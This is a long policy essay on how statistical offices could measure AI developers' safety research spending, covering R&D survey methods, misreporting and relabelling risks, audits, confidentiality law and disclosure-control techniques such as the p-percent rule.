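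Staff figures can also err in the other direction. If capability research is easier to automate and the developer lets 300 capability researchers go, safety's share of staff rises from 12 to 17 percent even though the developer does no more safety research. Similarly, if safety researchers find a way to run their experiments on half as many chips, their share of compute may fall although they are doing just as much work. An unchanged staff figure would at least show that the company hadn't disbanded the team.

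A statistical office should therefore ask for at least two of money, staff time and compute. National offices already collect the first two, so compute is the obvious addition. If developers would answer only two questions about safety, staff time and compute would be the best pair, because the money figure would largely repeat the compute figure and would also depend on whether the company rented or bought its chips.

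## How surveys collect the figures and how accurately firms report

Statistical offices can't observe research directly, so their R&D surveys rely on forms that companies fill in. The accuracy of the figures depends on how the person filling in the form interprets the questions and on what the office does when an answer is missing or looks wrong.

The American BERD survey is a good one to follow from start to finish because its sponsors publish their methods in detail. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) developed it with the Census Bureau, which collects and tabulates the answers.

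### One cycle of the American survey

The Census Bureau draws its survey sample from its Business Register, a database it compiles from tax returns, the economic census and its other surveys. For the 2023 survey, it found 1,157,000 for-profit companies with at least ten employees in the United States. About 32,000 of them had previously reported R&D. The Bureau selected 21,000 of those and 25,000 of the others, for a sample of 46,000.

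The survey always selects the companies with the largest research budgets and payrolls. Other companies have a lower chance of selection, sometimes only 1 in 250. A company selected at those odds counts as 250 companies, so if it mistakenly reports $100,000 of R&D, the national total rises by about $25 million.

A frontier developer would certainly receive the form if it were on the Bureau's list. In 2023 the Bureau found 100 large R&D performers from the previous year's sample missing from the new list, mainly because of mergers, acquisitions and other changes in company structure, and added them by hand. AI companies also restructure often, so whoever runs a safety survey should probably keep a separate list of developers and check it every year.

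The list also excludes non-profit organisations, so a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities would not receive the form. BERD collects figures on American companies' research abroad, but its headline total covers only research performed in the United States. Google's DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and safety research done there would belong in the British total instead. Anyone comparing developers would want each company's worldwide figure.

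US law requires companies to answer, but 28 percent of those surveyed in 2023 did not respond. Title 13 of the US Code sets a fine of up to $500 for refusing and up to $10,000 for a deliberately false answer, both negligible amounts for a company that spends billions on chips. General federal sentencing law may allow larger fines.

Most large research companies respond to the survey. Among companies with a record of R&D, respondents accounted for 94 percent of the group's research, according to the size estimates the Bureau had used to draw the sample.

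#### Inside the company

The Bureau sends the survey to one coordinator at each company, who has to get the answers from colleagues. The survey has more than 500 variables in seven sections. Accountants can answer most of the questions about R&D the company paid for, R&D others paid for, and assets. The section on R&D management and strategy is for the people who run research departments. The other sections cover general company information, human resources and taxes. Companies with less than $1 million of R&D get a shorter version of the detailed questions.

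If several departments complete the same section, the coordinator can combine their workbooks with a spreadsheet tool from the Census Bureau. The tool doesn't check for errors or illogical values, so the Bureau advises companies to look over the combined figures carefully.

This arrangement makes sense because nobody at a large company knows all the answers, but it would create a problem for a safety figure. A research manager might estimate that 10 percent of R&D was for safety while thinking only of the company's research teams, and an accountant might report an R&D total that includes thousands of product engineers. Multiplying the two would give a figure that is far too high. The coordinator would need to make sure both people used the same definition of R&D. The coordinator would also need figures from the engineers who allocate the company's chips, and the current form has no section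 for them.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau, data collection generally starts in the first three months of the year and continues for nine months. The questions cover the previous calendar year, but a company can use its financial year instead. For the 2024 survey, the bureau accepted any financial year ending between April 2024 and March 2025.

That flexibility would be a mistake in a survey of AI developers, because two companies' reporting years could be 11 months apart. If both were doubling their compute every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the one with the later year would report about 3.5 times as much compute, even if they were the same size on any given day. Safety's share of compute would be less affected, but the office should still require every company to report on the same twelve months.

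#### Checks and missing answers

The Bureau runs several hundred automated checks on the answers. About two-thirds test for arithmetic errors and contradictions, such as parts that don't add up to the total. The rest flag unusual values for an analyst, who may contact the company.

Some of the most useful corrections come from analysts who know roughly what a company should have reported. They found companies that had reported little or no R&D where experts expected a lot. Some were contract research organisations, which do research for paying customers and had recorded it as a cost of sales. The Bureau asked the largest of these organisations to resubmit their answers. An outside evaluator that a developer pays to invent safety tests could easily make the same mistake, and its research would then be missing from the figures.

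When a company leaves a question blank, analysts may be able to fill it in from its website or annual report. Otherwise the Bureau can estimate the answer from what the company reported the year before, or from the answers of similar companies. When a company doesn't respond at all, the Bureau gives more weight to comparable companies that did.

American businesses performed $722 billion of R&D in 2023. About 70 percent of that total came from companies' answers or other data of similar quality. The other 30 percent, roughly $217 billion, came from imputation and reweighting.

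NCSES also reports a relative standard error of 0.27 percent, or about $2 billion. This measures only the error that comes from surveying a sample instead of every company. NCSES publishes no estimate of the error that comes from companies misunderstanding the questions, although it lists differences in how companies interpret R&D as a known source of error.

A survey of all the frontier developers would have no sampling error, but missing answers would be much harder to fill in. If one of five developers refused to give a safety figure, the office couldn't sensibly assume that it resembled the other four, since the differences between developers are much of what people want to know. An analyst couldn't look up the figure in an annual report either. The office could use last year's answer, but that would be badly wrong if the company had just closed its safety team. Publishing no total that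 year would be better than guessing.

#### The wait for results

NCSES scheduled the survey's next release for 29 October 2026, almost 22 months after the end of 2024. SSTI says the 2024 total of $765 billion is 6.9 percent higher than the 2023 total. It is only 6 percent higher than the earlier 2023 figure of $722 billion, so NCSES may have revised that figure down to about $716 billion, or SSTI may have made a mistake.

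Such a delay would make a safety figure much less useful. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024. If the survey had included a question on safety research, its 2024 figures would have been due 29 months later. A survey of a few companies should be much faster because the office would check a handful of forms instead of tens of thousands.

NCSES can produce quicker estimates because the survey also asks companies how much R&D they expect to do in the following year. Its *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* uses those projections to estimate business R&D for 2024. A projection is a weak measure of safety research because a company can be optimistic without consequence. But the office could compare each projection with the amount the company reports a year later, which would be a good test of whether companies carry out their plans.

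The Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* reports that the agency discontinued the survey after the 2024 survey year and moved its questions to the Annual Business Survey. That survey is much larger, with a sample of 330,000 businesses for 2023. The larger sample would not improve the data from a safety question aimed at a few developers, because the Bureau would include them anyway.

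### The British survey and the small companies it missed

The Office for National Statistics runs the UK's BERD survey, which companies must answer under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947. For years the survey relied heavily on a list of companies known to do R&D. Such a list is efficient for finding large research companies, but new and small ones may do research for some time before anyone adds them.

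The office noticed a problem because British companies also claim tax relief for R&D, and the spending in their claims was far higher than the survey total. In 2022 it concluded that the survey had missed a lot of research at small companies. As an interim solution it reweighted the existing answers, which raised its estimate of business R&D in 2020 from about £27 billion to about £43 billion.

The British government had promised to raise R&D to 2.4 percent of national output by 2027. After the revision, an NCSES comparison of countries put the UK at a provisional 2.9 percent for 2021, so the country had passed the target years early, largely because statisticians had found research that was already going on. A government that set a target for safety research before anyone had measured it properly could also pass it largely because the measurement improved.

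A list of frontier developers is unlikely to miss £16 billion of research at small companies, because such companies can't afford to train the most capable models. But statisticians found that error by comparing the survey with records that companies had produced for another purpose, and a safety survey would still need a similar check. For example, a cloud provider's bills could confirm a developer's total compute, and payroll records could confirm the size of its research staff, though neither would show how much of the work was for safety.

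### Companies that removed spending from their answers

The British figures changed because the office had missed some companies. The American total for 2023 changed because some companies already in the survey stopped reporting ineligible spending.

NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022* calls the resulting figure "lower and more accurate". NCSES doesn't name the companies or publish how much spending they removed. It also decided not to revise the figures for 2022 and earlier, which presumably still include the same kind of spending. The figures for 2023 and after are therefore not comparable with the older ones.

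The drop in reported growth gives a rough idea of how much companies removed from their reported figures. SSTI's *Growth in real business R&D expenditures comes to a halt in 2023* reports that business R&D rose by only $29 billion that year, after average increases of $59 billion a year from 2018 to 2022. If the true increase in 2023 was also about $59 billion, companies removed about $30 billion. If R&D growth actually slowed, they removed less, and if R&D kept growing at the earlier rate of nearly 12 percent, they removed over $50 billion.

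SSTI's headline shows how easily such a change can be reported as a change in the economy. Business R&D hardly grew after inflation in the published figures, but at least part of the slowdown came from companies correcting their forms.

Companies had to remove billions of dollars to change the national total noticeably. With only five developers, it would take much less. Suppose each reports $300 million of safety research, for a total of $1.5 billion. One of them also spends $600 million on running established tests and monitoring its models. If a new finance director reclassifies this spending as research because researchers read the results, the total rises by 40 percent to $2.1 billion. The next finance director may change it back, and anyone watching the total would think safety research had grown sharply and then shrunk.

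None of this requires dishonesty. In the American case, the companies were apparently improving their answers. If the office made a mistake, it was in not collecting the 2022 figures again on the new basis. Doing that for thousands of companies would have been difficult, though it would be easy in a survey of five.

### Amazon and the missing dividing line

Some companies may deny that a correct answer exists. Most large technology companies report an R&D expense, but Amazon reports "technology and infrastructure", which combines research and development with work such as maintaining its online stores and running data centres. Amazon defended this to the Securities and Exchange Commission by saying that it couldn't draw a precise line around its research.

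Amazon reported $85.6 billion for this item in 2023, equal to about 12 percent of the R&D American businesses performed that year. The comparison is loose, because Amazon's figure is worldwide and includes a lot of spending that isn't research, but it suggests how much the total can depend on one company. If reasonable accountants could put the research share anywhere between 40 and 80 percent, their estimates could differ by as much as $34 billion, more than the increase in American business R&D in 2023.

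Any split of an engineer's time is partly a matter of judgement, so Amazon's argument has some merit, but some splits are still better than others. Spending the year designing a new chip is probably research, for example, and replacing failed servers is not. Amazon could report a low estimate that included only the clear cases and a high one that also included the doubtful ones.

A statistical office could ask AI developers for the same kind of range. If a developer reported spending between $200 million and $500 million on safety research, readers would know that the definition left $300 million in doubt, which they could not learn from a single figure of $350 million. If the range stayed that wide for several years, the office would have good reason to improve its instructions.

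### Relabelled research in China

The errors described so far could all be unintentional. The best evidence on how companies report R&D when they have something to gain comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which studied a Chinese tax cut.

Under the Chinese programme, a company that qualified as a high-technology enterprise paid corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of 25 percent. One condition was that its R&D spending exceed a set share of its sales, which from 2008 was 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

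With a threshold like this, a small increase in R&D can save a company a lot of tax. Suppose a medium-sized company has sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million yuan and R&D of 3.5 million yuan. Another 500,000 yuan of R&D would bring it to 4 percent of sales and, if it meets the other conditions, save it 1 million yuan in tax. It could get there by hiring more engineers or by relabelling 500,000 yuan of ordinary office expenses as research.

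Chen and colleagues used tax records to find out which of these companies did. Far more companies reported R&D just above the thresholds than just below them, so companies were clearly responding to the tax cut. That alone doesn't show cheating, since some may have done more research to qualify. But Chinese accounts included R&D under administrative expenses, and companies' other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds, as one would expect if they had moved costs from one line to the other.

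The researchers then built a model of how companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs, fitted it to the data, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D. That figure depends on the model, but the drop in other expenses is visible in the data without it. They also found that the tax cut led companies to do more real research, so only part of the reported increase was relabelling.

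These companies were reporting to the tax authorities with money at stake, so the 24 percent shouldn't be applied to a confidential survey. A developer gets no tax cut for reporting a lot of safety research to a statistical office, and if only an industry total is published, it gets no public credit for its own answer either.

An AI developer may have other reasons to exaggerate, though. All the developers would benefit if a high total for safety research persuaded politicians that new regulation was unnecessary. In a survey of five developers, each could raise the total enough to matter without coordinating with the others, which hardly any company could do in a survey of 46,000. They also wouldn't need to lie, because so much of their work serves both safety and capability that a generous reading of the instructions might be enough.

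Firms would be much more tempted to relabel other research as safety research if the government used their answers to enforce a minimum. Suppose the law required a third of research spending to go to safety, the share that Bengio and his co-authors proposed for AI R&D budgets. A developer that spent 30 percent of a $3 billion research budget on safety could comply by moving $100 million from capability research to safety research or, at almost no cost, by relabelling a $100 million project.

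With only five companies, an office couldn't look for suspicious clusters just above the threshold, as Chen and colleagues did with many thousands, because two developers at 34 percent might be a coincidence. But it could use their other test and check whether reported safety research rose by about as much as a neighbouring category fell while the same people kept working on the same projects. The office would also need figures for capability research and safety operations to do this, which is another reason to collect more than a single safety number.

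### Records, liaison staff and audits

Better records are the easiest remedy. NCSES notes that the quality of a company's accounting and staff records often depends on its size, its activities and its willingness to accommodate government surveys. A developer could keep a short file with a paragraph on each borderline project, explaining why it did or didn't count the work as safety research. The next person to fill in the form could then make the same decisions, and an outsider could see what had changed. A company could still exaggerate, but it would have to put its reasons in writing.

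A statistical office can also assign trained staff to particular companies. The Census Bureau treats some large companies as "account manager companies", and its analysts fill gaps in their answers individually rather than by formula. NCSES also tests questions before using them and interviews companies about their answers.

One small team should handle every company in a survey of AI developers. Someone who had visited two developers would probably notice if only one of them counted red-teaming as safety research, which two people who had each visited one developer might miss. The team could then write a rule and send it to every company. Its members would need to understand how developers train and test models, and a government office might struggle to pay enough to hire them. The team would also depend on what the companies chose to show it, and after a few years it might come to see borderline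 cases the way the companies did.

The team would be especially useful in the first years. NCSES dropped some questions from a predecessor of BERD because companies reported the data badly in the first two cycles. That is reasonable for a survey with hundreds of questions whose respondents complain about the burden. But if the survey's purpose is to measure safety research, two years of bad data would be a reason to rewrite the question and spend more time with the companies.

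Records and liaison staff would do little about a company determined to mislead, so the office would need audits, in which someone independent examines the work behind the figures. For example, the British tax authority, HMRC, checked a random sample of claims for R&D tax relief from 2020–21 and estimated that error and fraud made up about a quarter of the cost of the scheme for small and medium-sized companies. These claims were part of the evidence that the official survey's figures were too low, so statisticians may also need to verify the records they compare surveys against.

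Auditing every safety project would be expensive, but a small random sample could reveal substantial relabelling if each project's chance of selection were proportional to its cost. The Census Bureau selects many of its companies in a similar way, in proportion to their size. Under this method, a $50 million project would be five times as likely to be picked as a $10 million one. If a developer had relabelled 24 percent of its reported safety spending, ten random picks would include at least one relabelled project about 94 percent of the time, and twenty picks would do so over 99 percent of the time.

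Small exaggerations would be harder to catch. If only 5 percent of the spending was relabelled, ten picks would miss it 60 percent of the time. The calculation also holds only if an auditor can recognise a relabelled project. An auditor would easily spot an office expense in the safety budget, but not a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful, and the developer could defend its answer in good faith.

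Audits may also make companies less cooperative. Companies tell statistical offices things they would not tell a regulator, partly because the office promises not to use the answers against them. If the auditors came from an enforcement agency, developers would have their lawyers write the answers, and lawyers are unlikely to give the most informative answer to an ambiguous question. The statistical office could reduce this risk by using audits only to correct the figures and not penalizing companies that kept records and interpreted the instructions reasonably.

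An office should probably start with common records and one liaison team, and audit about ten projects per developer in the first year. It could then estimate how much the companies exaggerated before anyone attached a target or penalty to the results, and later check whether the exaggeration had grown.

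## Publishing totals without revealing a company

A developer would hesitate to tell a statistical office what it spends on safety research if the answer could reach a competitor or a regulator. The law limits what officials may do with the answers, and statisticians check each total before publication so that nobody can work out one company's figure from it. The law should protect AI developers about as well as it protects other companies, but it is much harder to stop people from working out a company's figure when only a handful of companies contribute to the total.

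### What the law promises

Companies must answer the American survey, and in return the federal census law, *Title 13* of the U.S. Code, restricts what the Census Bureau can do with their answers. The Bureau may use the answers only for the statistical purposes for which companies supplied them, and it may not publish anything that would identify a company's data. Only sworn officers and employees may examine a company's form. An AI regulator therefore can't get a developer's answers from the Bureau.

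The protection also covers the copy that a company keeps. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand the St. Regis Paper Company's own file copies of its census forms. Congress changed the law the following year. These copies are now immune from legal process, and nobody can use them as evidence without the company's consent. The immunity seems to cover only the form, though, so a regulator with the power to demand a developer's payroll and computing records could presumably still work out the safety budget from those.

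A more general law in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code would matter if an agency other than the Census Bureau ran the survey. It applies to any federal agency that collects data for exclusively statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. An official who knowingly discloses a protected answer faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

An older version of this law, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002), defines the uses that the pledge rules out, including any regulatory, law enforcement or other purpose that affects the rights or benefits of an identifiable company, and release under the Freedom of Information Act. If a developer reported spending 2 percent of its research budget on safety, an agency couldn't use that answer to fine it or deny it a licence, and a journalist couldn't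 get the form through a public records request.

The government can't collect answers under this pledge and later use them to enforce a rule. If an agency wants data for other purposes, it must keep those data separate and tell the public before collecting them. A legal minimum for safety research would therefore need its own reporting system, and the statistical survey could continue alongside it. This separation is probably a developer's best reason to answer the survey honestly.

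The promise of confidentiality has limits. Another part of *Title 44* of the U.S. Code lets an agency pass a company's answers to prosecutors if it suspects the company of deliberately giving false ones, unless a different federal law forbids it. The law also does not stop Congress from obtaining data for a statistical purpose. An agency can appoint outside specialists as agents to do statistical work, subject to the same penalties. That could help an office that struggles to hire AI experts, but many of those experts have worked for one developer and may later work for another.

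Approved researchers can study individual companies' answers to the American survey at secure centres, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The Census Bureau considers the risk of disclosure when it evaluates their proposals. Removing the names may disguise most companies in a file of 46,000, but anyone who follows the industry could identify each company in a file of five AI developers from its total spending. The office should therefore probably not offer this kind of access.

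European law is similar in principle. A 2009 EU regulation on European statistics allows confidential answers to be used only for statistics unless the company has unambiguously agreed to another use, and it leaves penalties to the member states. In the UK, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 makes unlawful disclosure a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. But the British act has broader exceptions, which permit disclosure under a court order, for a criminal investigation, or to an intelligence service in the interests of national security. Because of these exceptions, a developer's lawyers might advise it to be more careful with a British form than an American one.

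### How many companies a total needs

A published total can reveal what a company reported, even if its form is kept secret. The 2002 act treats data as identifiable if a reader could reasonably infer the company's identity "by either direct or indirect means". Agencies therefore check their tables before release, as NCSES (2026) did with the latest results of the Annual Business Survey.

SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a technical guide for statistical offices, describes the usual checks for whether a total reveals a company's figure. Offices assume that anyone trying to uncover it is a competitor, since competitors know the industry and can subtract their own figures from the total.

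The simplest check is whether a total covers a minimum number of companies, usually three. A total for one company is that company's figure, and a total for two lets each subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three or more, no company can do this alone, although if there are exactly three, two could pool their figures to find the third's.

A higher minimum could guard against this kind of cooperation. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, found no clear answer about the best minimum beyond the obvious point that a higher one reduces risk but makes the statistics less useful. He also warns that a high minimum may mask new risks. In an industry of five developers, a minimum of ten would rule out every total, so an office would have to accept a low one to publish anything.

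Sampling usually gives companies some extra protection, because outsiders may not know which ones answered. *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys*, the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British officials, notes that this uncertainty disappears when the data cover most of the eligible population. Everyone would know which companies were in a survey of all the frontier developers.

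### Totals that one company dominates

A total can include the minimum number of companies and still reveal what one of them spent. If one developer accounts for 99 percent of the spending, the total is a very good estimate of that developer's spending, however many others there are. Statistical offices therefore also check how concentrated the spending is.

A dominance rule withholds a total if the largest one or two companies account for more than a set percentage of it. An example from SDCTools shows why checking only the largest company is a mistake. Two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. Each is well below a 90 percent limit, so the office publishes the total. The smaller company can then subtract its own 49,000 and work out that its rival's figure is at most 51,000, only 2 percent above the true figure.

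The p-percent rule deals with this directly. The office adds up what remains of the total after removing the two largest contributors, and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p percent of the largest contribution. In symbols, where X is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, the office withholds X if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The rule focuses on the second-largest company because it can make the closest estimate of the largest company's spending. It can subtract its own spending from the total, leaving X − x₂, and no other competitor has as much to subtract. The estimate is too high by exactly the amount that the smaller companies spend, so it is very close if they spend very little.

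Suppose five developers, A to E, report their spending on safety research in millions of dollars, and the office sets p at 10. The table shows two versions of the industry.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Remainder without A and B | 10% of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced industry | 400 | 250 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 850 | 200 | 40 | Publish |
| Concentrated industry | 900 | 500 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 1,470 | 70 | 90 | Withhold |

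In the balanced industry, B can subtract its own 250 from the total of 850 and conclude that A spends at most 600. That is 50 percent too high, so publishing the total poses little risk to A. In the concentrated industry, B can subtract its 500 from 1,470 and get a limit of 970, only about 8 percent more than A spends. The office has to withhold the concentrated industry's total, even though five companies contributed to each total.

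A dominance rule for the two largest companies would give the same results here. The equivalent limit is about 91 percent, and A and B account for 76 percent of the balanced total and 95 percent of the concentrated one. SDCTools prefers the p-percent rule because the dominance rule sometimes withholds safe totals. For example, if two companies contribute 52,000 and 50,000 to a total of 110,000, their combined share exceeds the limit, but the smaller company's best estimate of the larger one's contribution is still 15 percent too high.

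Offices must keep the value of p secret. If B knew that p was 10, it could infer from the publication of the balanced total that the remainder was at least 10 percent of A's spending. Its upper limit for A would then fall from 600 to about 545.

The p-percent rule also assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller companies. In the balanced industry, suppose B can estimate from C, D and E's papers and staff lists that the three together spend 200, give or take 15 percent. B can then put A's spending between 370 and 430, which is within 8 percent of the true figure. A stricter version of the rule accounts for such knowledge and would require withholding the balanced industry's total too. AI researchers often move between developers, so the stricter version seems more realistic for this industry.

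Mergers can also make a total unsafe to publish. Offices should treat companies with the same owner as one, because the owner knows all their figures. If A bought C and D, the balanced total would still be 850, but A would account for 580 of it and the remainder would drop to 20. The office would have to stop publishing the total, even though the research had not changed.

### When a company publishes its own figure

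Developers that disclose their safety spending make it harder for the office to protect the others. In the balanced industry, suppose B announces that it spent 250. C can subtract that and its own 120 from the total and estimate A's spending at 480. That is 20 percent too high, so the office can still publish the total. If C also announces its figure, D can subtract 250, 120 and its own 60 to get an estimate of 420. That is only 5 percent above A's true figure, so the office has to withhold the total.

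SDCTools describes an extreme case in which 99 of 100 companies are listed on the stock market and must publish the figures that go into a total, so anyone can work out what the remaining company reported. The guide expresses doubt that an office should therefore raise its minimum to 101 companies for every table, since the office usually can't tell which figures outsiders already have. With only five developers, the office could check which figures are already public.

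Timing would be a bigger problem, because the office couldn't take back a published total if B and C announced their figures a month later. It could ask all developers about their plans before each release, but a company might change its mind or have to disclose a figure when it sold shares. Anthropic's published compute shares are less dangerous, because they cover a sample week and exclude salaries. Still, a competitor could combine them with the company's accounts to make a rough estimate, then use the official total to improve it.

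Companies can also help by publishing their own figures. If A and B both did so in the concentrated industry, the office would only have to protect C, D and E, which spend 40, 20 and 10. D's best estimate of C's spending would be 50, which is 25 percent too high, so the office could publish the total.

### Splitting the total by country or topic

Users of a safety total would soon ask which countries and topics the money went to. Each split creates smaller totals that the office has to check separately. Suppose A, B and C do all their research in the United States and D and E do all theirs in the UK. The American total of 770 is safe on its own, but the British total of 80 covers only two companies, so the office must withhold it. It must also withhold either the American total or the combined total of 850, because subtracting one from the other would reveal the British total.

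Statisticians call the extra withholding secondary suppression. People easily underestimate how much of it a table needs. The table below uses numbers from an SDCTools example, relabelled as spending on three kinds of safety research in two countries. The office wants to protect the American figure for training methods, so it has hidden that figure and three others.

| Millions of dollars | United States | UK | Total |
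|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | hidden | hidden | 70 |
| Interpretability | hidden | hidden | 30 |
| Testing | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 70 | 160 |

A reader can still work out a range for the hidden figure. Testing accounts for 30 of the American total of 90, so the two hidden American figures must add up to 60. The two countries together spend at most 30 on interpretability, so American spending on training methods is between 30 and 60. The office has to decide whether this range is wide enough to protect the companies behind the figure.

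If only one developer works on training methods in the UK, it knows the hidden British figure because that figure is its own. It can subtract it from 70 to get the exact American figure. SDCTools therefore warns against a row with only two hidden figures if each comes from a single company. In an industry of five developers, many figures would come from a single company.

The office also has to check each table against every other table it publishes. A figure it withholds from a table of countries may appear in a table of topics, or a reader may be able to calculate it from the two. If American and British offices both ran surveys, they would have to coordinate what they withheld, possibly without being allowed to see each other's completed forms.

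Secondary suppression is tolerable in large tables because there are many figures to choose from. In one test on artificial tables of 460 to about 148,000 figures, a method that SDCTools describes hid an extra 4 to 15 percent of the figures to protect the sensitive ones. These extra figures made up less than 4 percent of the total value. In a table with only six figures besides the totals, protecting one sensitive figure can mean hiding most of the table.

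An office should therefore plan to publish very few totals for AI safety research. It can still ask developers about capability research, dual-purpose projects and safety operations, and it needs those answers to check for relabelling. It should decide which totals matter most before it publishes any, because each published total restricts what it can release later.

### Ranges and shares

An office that has to withhold the concentrated total of 1,470 could publish a range instead. The upper end would need to be at least 1,490, so that B's estimate of A could be as high as 990, 10 percent above the true figure. A range of 1,400 to 1,500 would be enough. B might guess a total of 1,450 and get quite close to A's figure, but it couldn't be sure.

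The office should fix its ranges before it sees the answers. If it centered each range on the true total, readers could find the total by taking the midpoint.

SDCTools reports that offices have not adopted a method for publishing ranges in large tables, partly because most users seem to prefer exact figures and partly because the method affects more of the figures. Neither objection matters much here, because there is currently no official figure for developers' spending on safety research, and a range 100 wide is narrow compared with the uncertainty about what counts as safety research. A range is probably the best substitute for a total that fails the p-percent rule.

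Publishing safety's share of research spending is usually safer than publishing the amount. SDCTools notes that ratios don't normally need protection unless readers can closely estimate the denominator. For AI developers they often could, since listed companies publish their R&D expense. If readers knew that the five developers spent a total of 20,000 on research, they could calculate the 1,470 spent on safety from a share of 7.35 percent. If the share were rounded to 7 percent, they could only work out that the amount was between 1,300 and 1,500, which is a wide enough range.

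The office could also average the five companies' shares without weighting them by size. If the shares were 5, 6, 8, 12 and 14 percent, the average would be 9 percent. The developer at 12 percent could work out only that the other four shares added up to 33, which reveals little about the one at 14. The average would be a useful second figure, but it measures how much priority a typical developer gives to safety, and a tiny developer counts as much as the largest. A median would be worse, because the median of five shares is one company's exact answer.

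### Averages over several years and a wider group

Combining several years doesn't help if the same company dominates every year. If companies in the concentrated industry reported the same figures for three years, the remainder would rise from 70 to 210, but 10 percent of A's spending would rise from 90 to 270.

Combining two years can help if the smaller developers grow. Suppose C's spending increases from 40 to 300 in the second year and nothing else changes. The two-year total of 3,200 is safe to publish, and so is the second year's total of 1,730. But the office can't publish both, because subtracting one from the other gives the first year's total of 1,470, which it withheld. Most users would presumably choose the newer annual figure. Two-year averages would also delay the discovery that a developer had closed its safety team, which is one of the main things people would want the figures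 to show.

Including smaller developers is more promising. Adding ten small companies that each spend 5 would raise the concentrated total to 1,520 and the remainder to 120, which is enough to pass. B's best estimate of A's spending would be 13 percent too high. The small companies would account for only about 3 percent of the total, so it would still mostly describe the frontier developers.

This protects A only if B doesn't know what the small companies spend. Including a non-profit laboratory that publishes its accounts wouldn't help protect A, because B could subtract its figure too. The office also couldn't publish a separate total for the small companies.

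### Asking companies for permission

The general American confidentiality law lets an agency disclose an identifiable answer if the company gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law forbids it. Title 13 bans publications that identify a company and doesn't list consent as an exception, so it is less clear whether consent would be enough in a Census Bureau survey. The EU regulation explicitly allows a company to agree to publication.

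A company can let the office publish a total that might reveal its figure without agreeing to release the figure itself. SDCTools calls this a waiver and adjusts the p-percent rule for it. If A signs a waiver in the concentrated industry, the office only has to protect the other four companies. The closest estimate of a protected figure is then A's estimate of B's. A subtracts its own 900 from the total of 1,470 and gets 570, which is 14 percent above B's actual figure, so the office can publish the total.

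That result depends on A keeping its exact figure private. If A announced that it had spent 900, C could subtract that and its own 40 to get 530, only 6 percent more than B spent. The office would have to ask A to accept some exposure but not to announce its spending, which is an odd request because A has just volunteered to be more open.

European foreign trade statistics provide a precedent for going further. The normal rules would hide a very large part of those tables, so offices protect only the companies that ask for it. SDCTools reports that there were no serious complaints for a long time, and a 2004 EU regulation provides the legal basis for the practice. A safety survey could likewise publish totals unless a developer objected. However, trade statistics cover thousands of companies, and few people notice when one objects. If the total for five developers disappeared, journalists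 would ask each of them whether it was responsible. That pressure might be welcome, but companies could reasonably question whether their consent was voluntary.

### Adding noise

An office can also change the figures slightly before it publishes them. One method, controlled tabular adjustment, replaces sensitive figures with safe ones and changes other figures as little as possible so that everything still adds up. Another method multiplies each company's answer by a secret random factor before adding up the answers. The Census Bureau has used this method in County Business Patterns, its annual statistics on local business activity, since the 2007 edition.

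The random changes mostly cancel out across thousands of companies, but not across five. If the factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, the published figure for the concentrated industry could be anywhere from 1,323 to 1,617. A reader who saw it rise by 10 percent the next year couldn't tell whether safety research had grown. The office could partly fix this by keeping each company's factor the same every year, so that if every company's figure grew by 10 percent, the published total would too.

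A range would still be better in most cases because it gives similar protection and makes the uncertainty obvious. People will quote a figure like 1,538 as if it were exact.

### Calculating a total without collecting the answers

Some companies may not trust any office with their figures. Secure joint computation lets them calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures.

A simple version needs two organisations that don't share data with each other, such as a university and a trade association. In the balanced industry, A spent 400. Its computer picks a random number, say 7,312, and sends it to the trade association. It then adds 400 and sends the result, 7,712, to the university. The other developers do the same with their own figures. Each organisation adds up the numbers it received, and the difference between the two sums is 850, the developers' total spending. Neither organisation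 can work out what A spent unless they compare A's two numbers.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, has used this approach to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Employers that had signed a voluntary pledge wanted to help but didn't want to hand over their payroll data, so researchers at Boston University built software that combined the data without revealing any one employer's figures. In 2016, 69 employers contributed pay data on about 112,600 people, among whom women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The following year, with 114 employers taking part, the figure was 76 cents.

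The Boston project shows that competing employers will contribute sensitive figures through secure computation, and that the software is simple enough for ordinary personnel departments. But its total covered dozens of employers. With only five AI developers, secure computation would hide each developer's answer, and B could still subtract its 500 from the total of 1,470, as before. The developers would have to include the p-percent test in the calculation, so that the software released the total only if it passed the test.

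They would also lose most of the checks that make official surveys reliable. If a developer entered its spending in thousands of dollars instead of millions, or counted routine monitoring as research, nobody could see the answer and call to ask about it. The software could reject impossible values, but it couldn't determine whether a training method was safety research.

American confidentiality laws are strong, so developers who avoided the statistical office would, in most cases, probably lose more in accuracy than they gained in secrecy. The method makes more sense between statistical offices. If American and British statisticians had each checked their own developers' answers but couldn't legally exchange them, they could use the method to calculate a joint total and test whether it was safe to publish.

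## Who could run such a survey and what it would be good for

The closest existing proposal is in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, where Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for AI companies to report sensitive figures in confidence. Governments might then publish only industry-wide totals. This is much like an official R&D survey, but the paper mentions neither the Frascati Manual nor a statistical office. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed using either to measure AI safety research.

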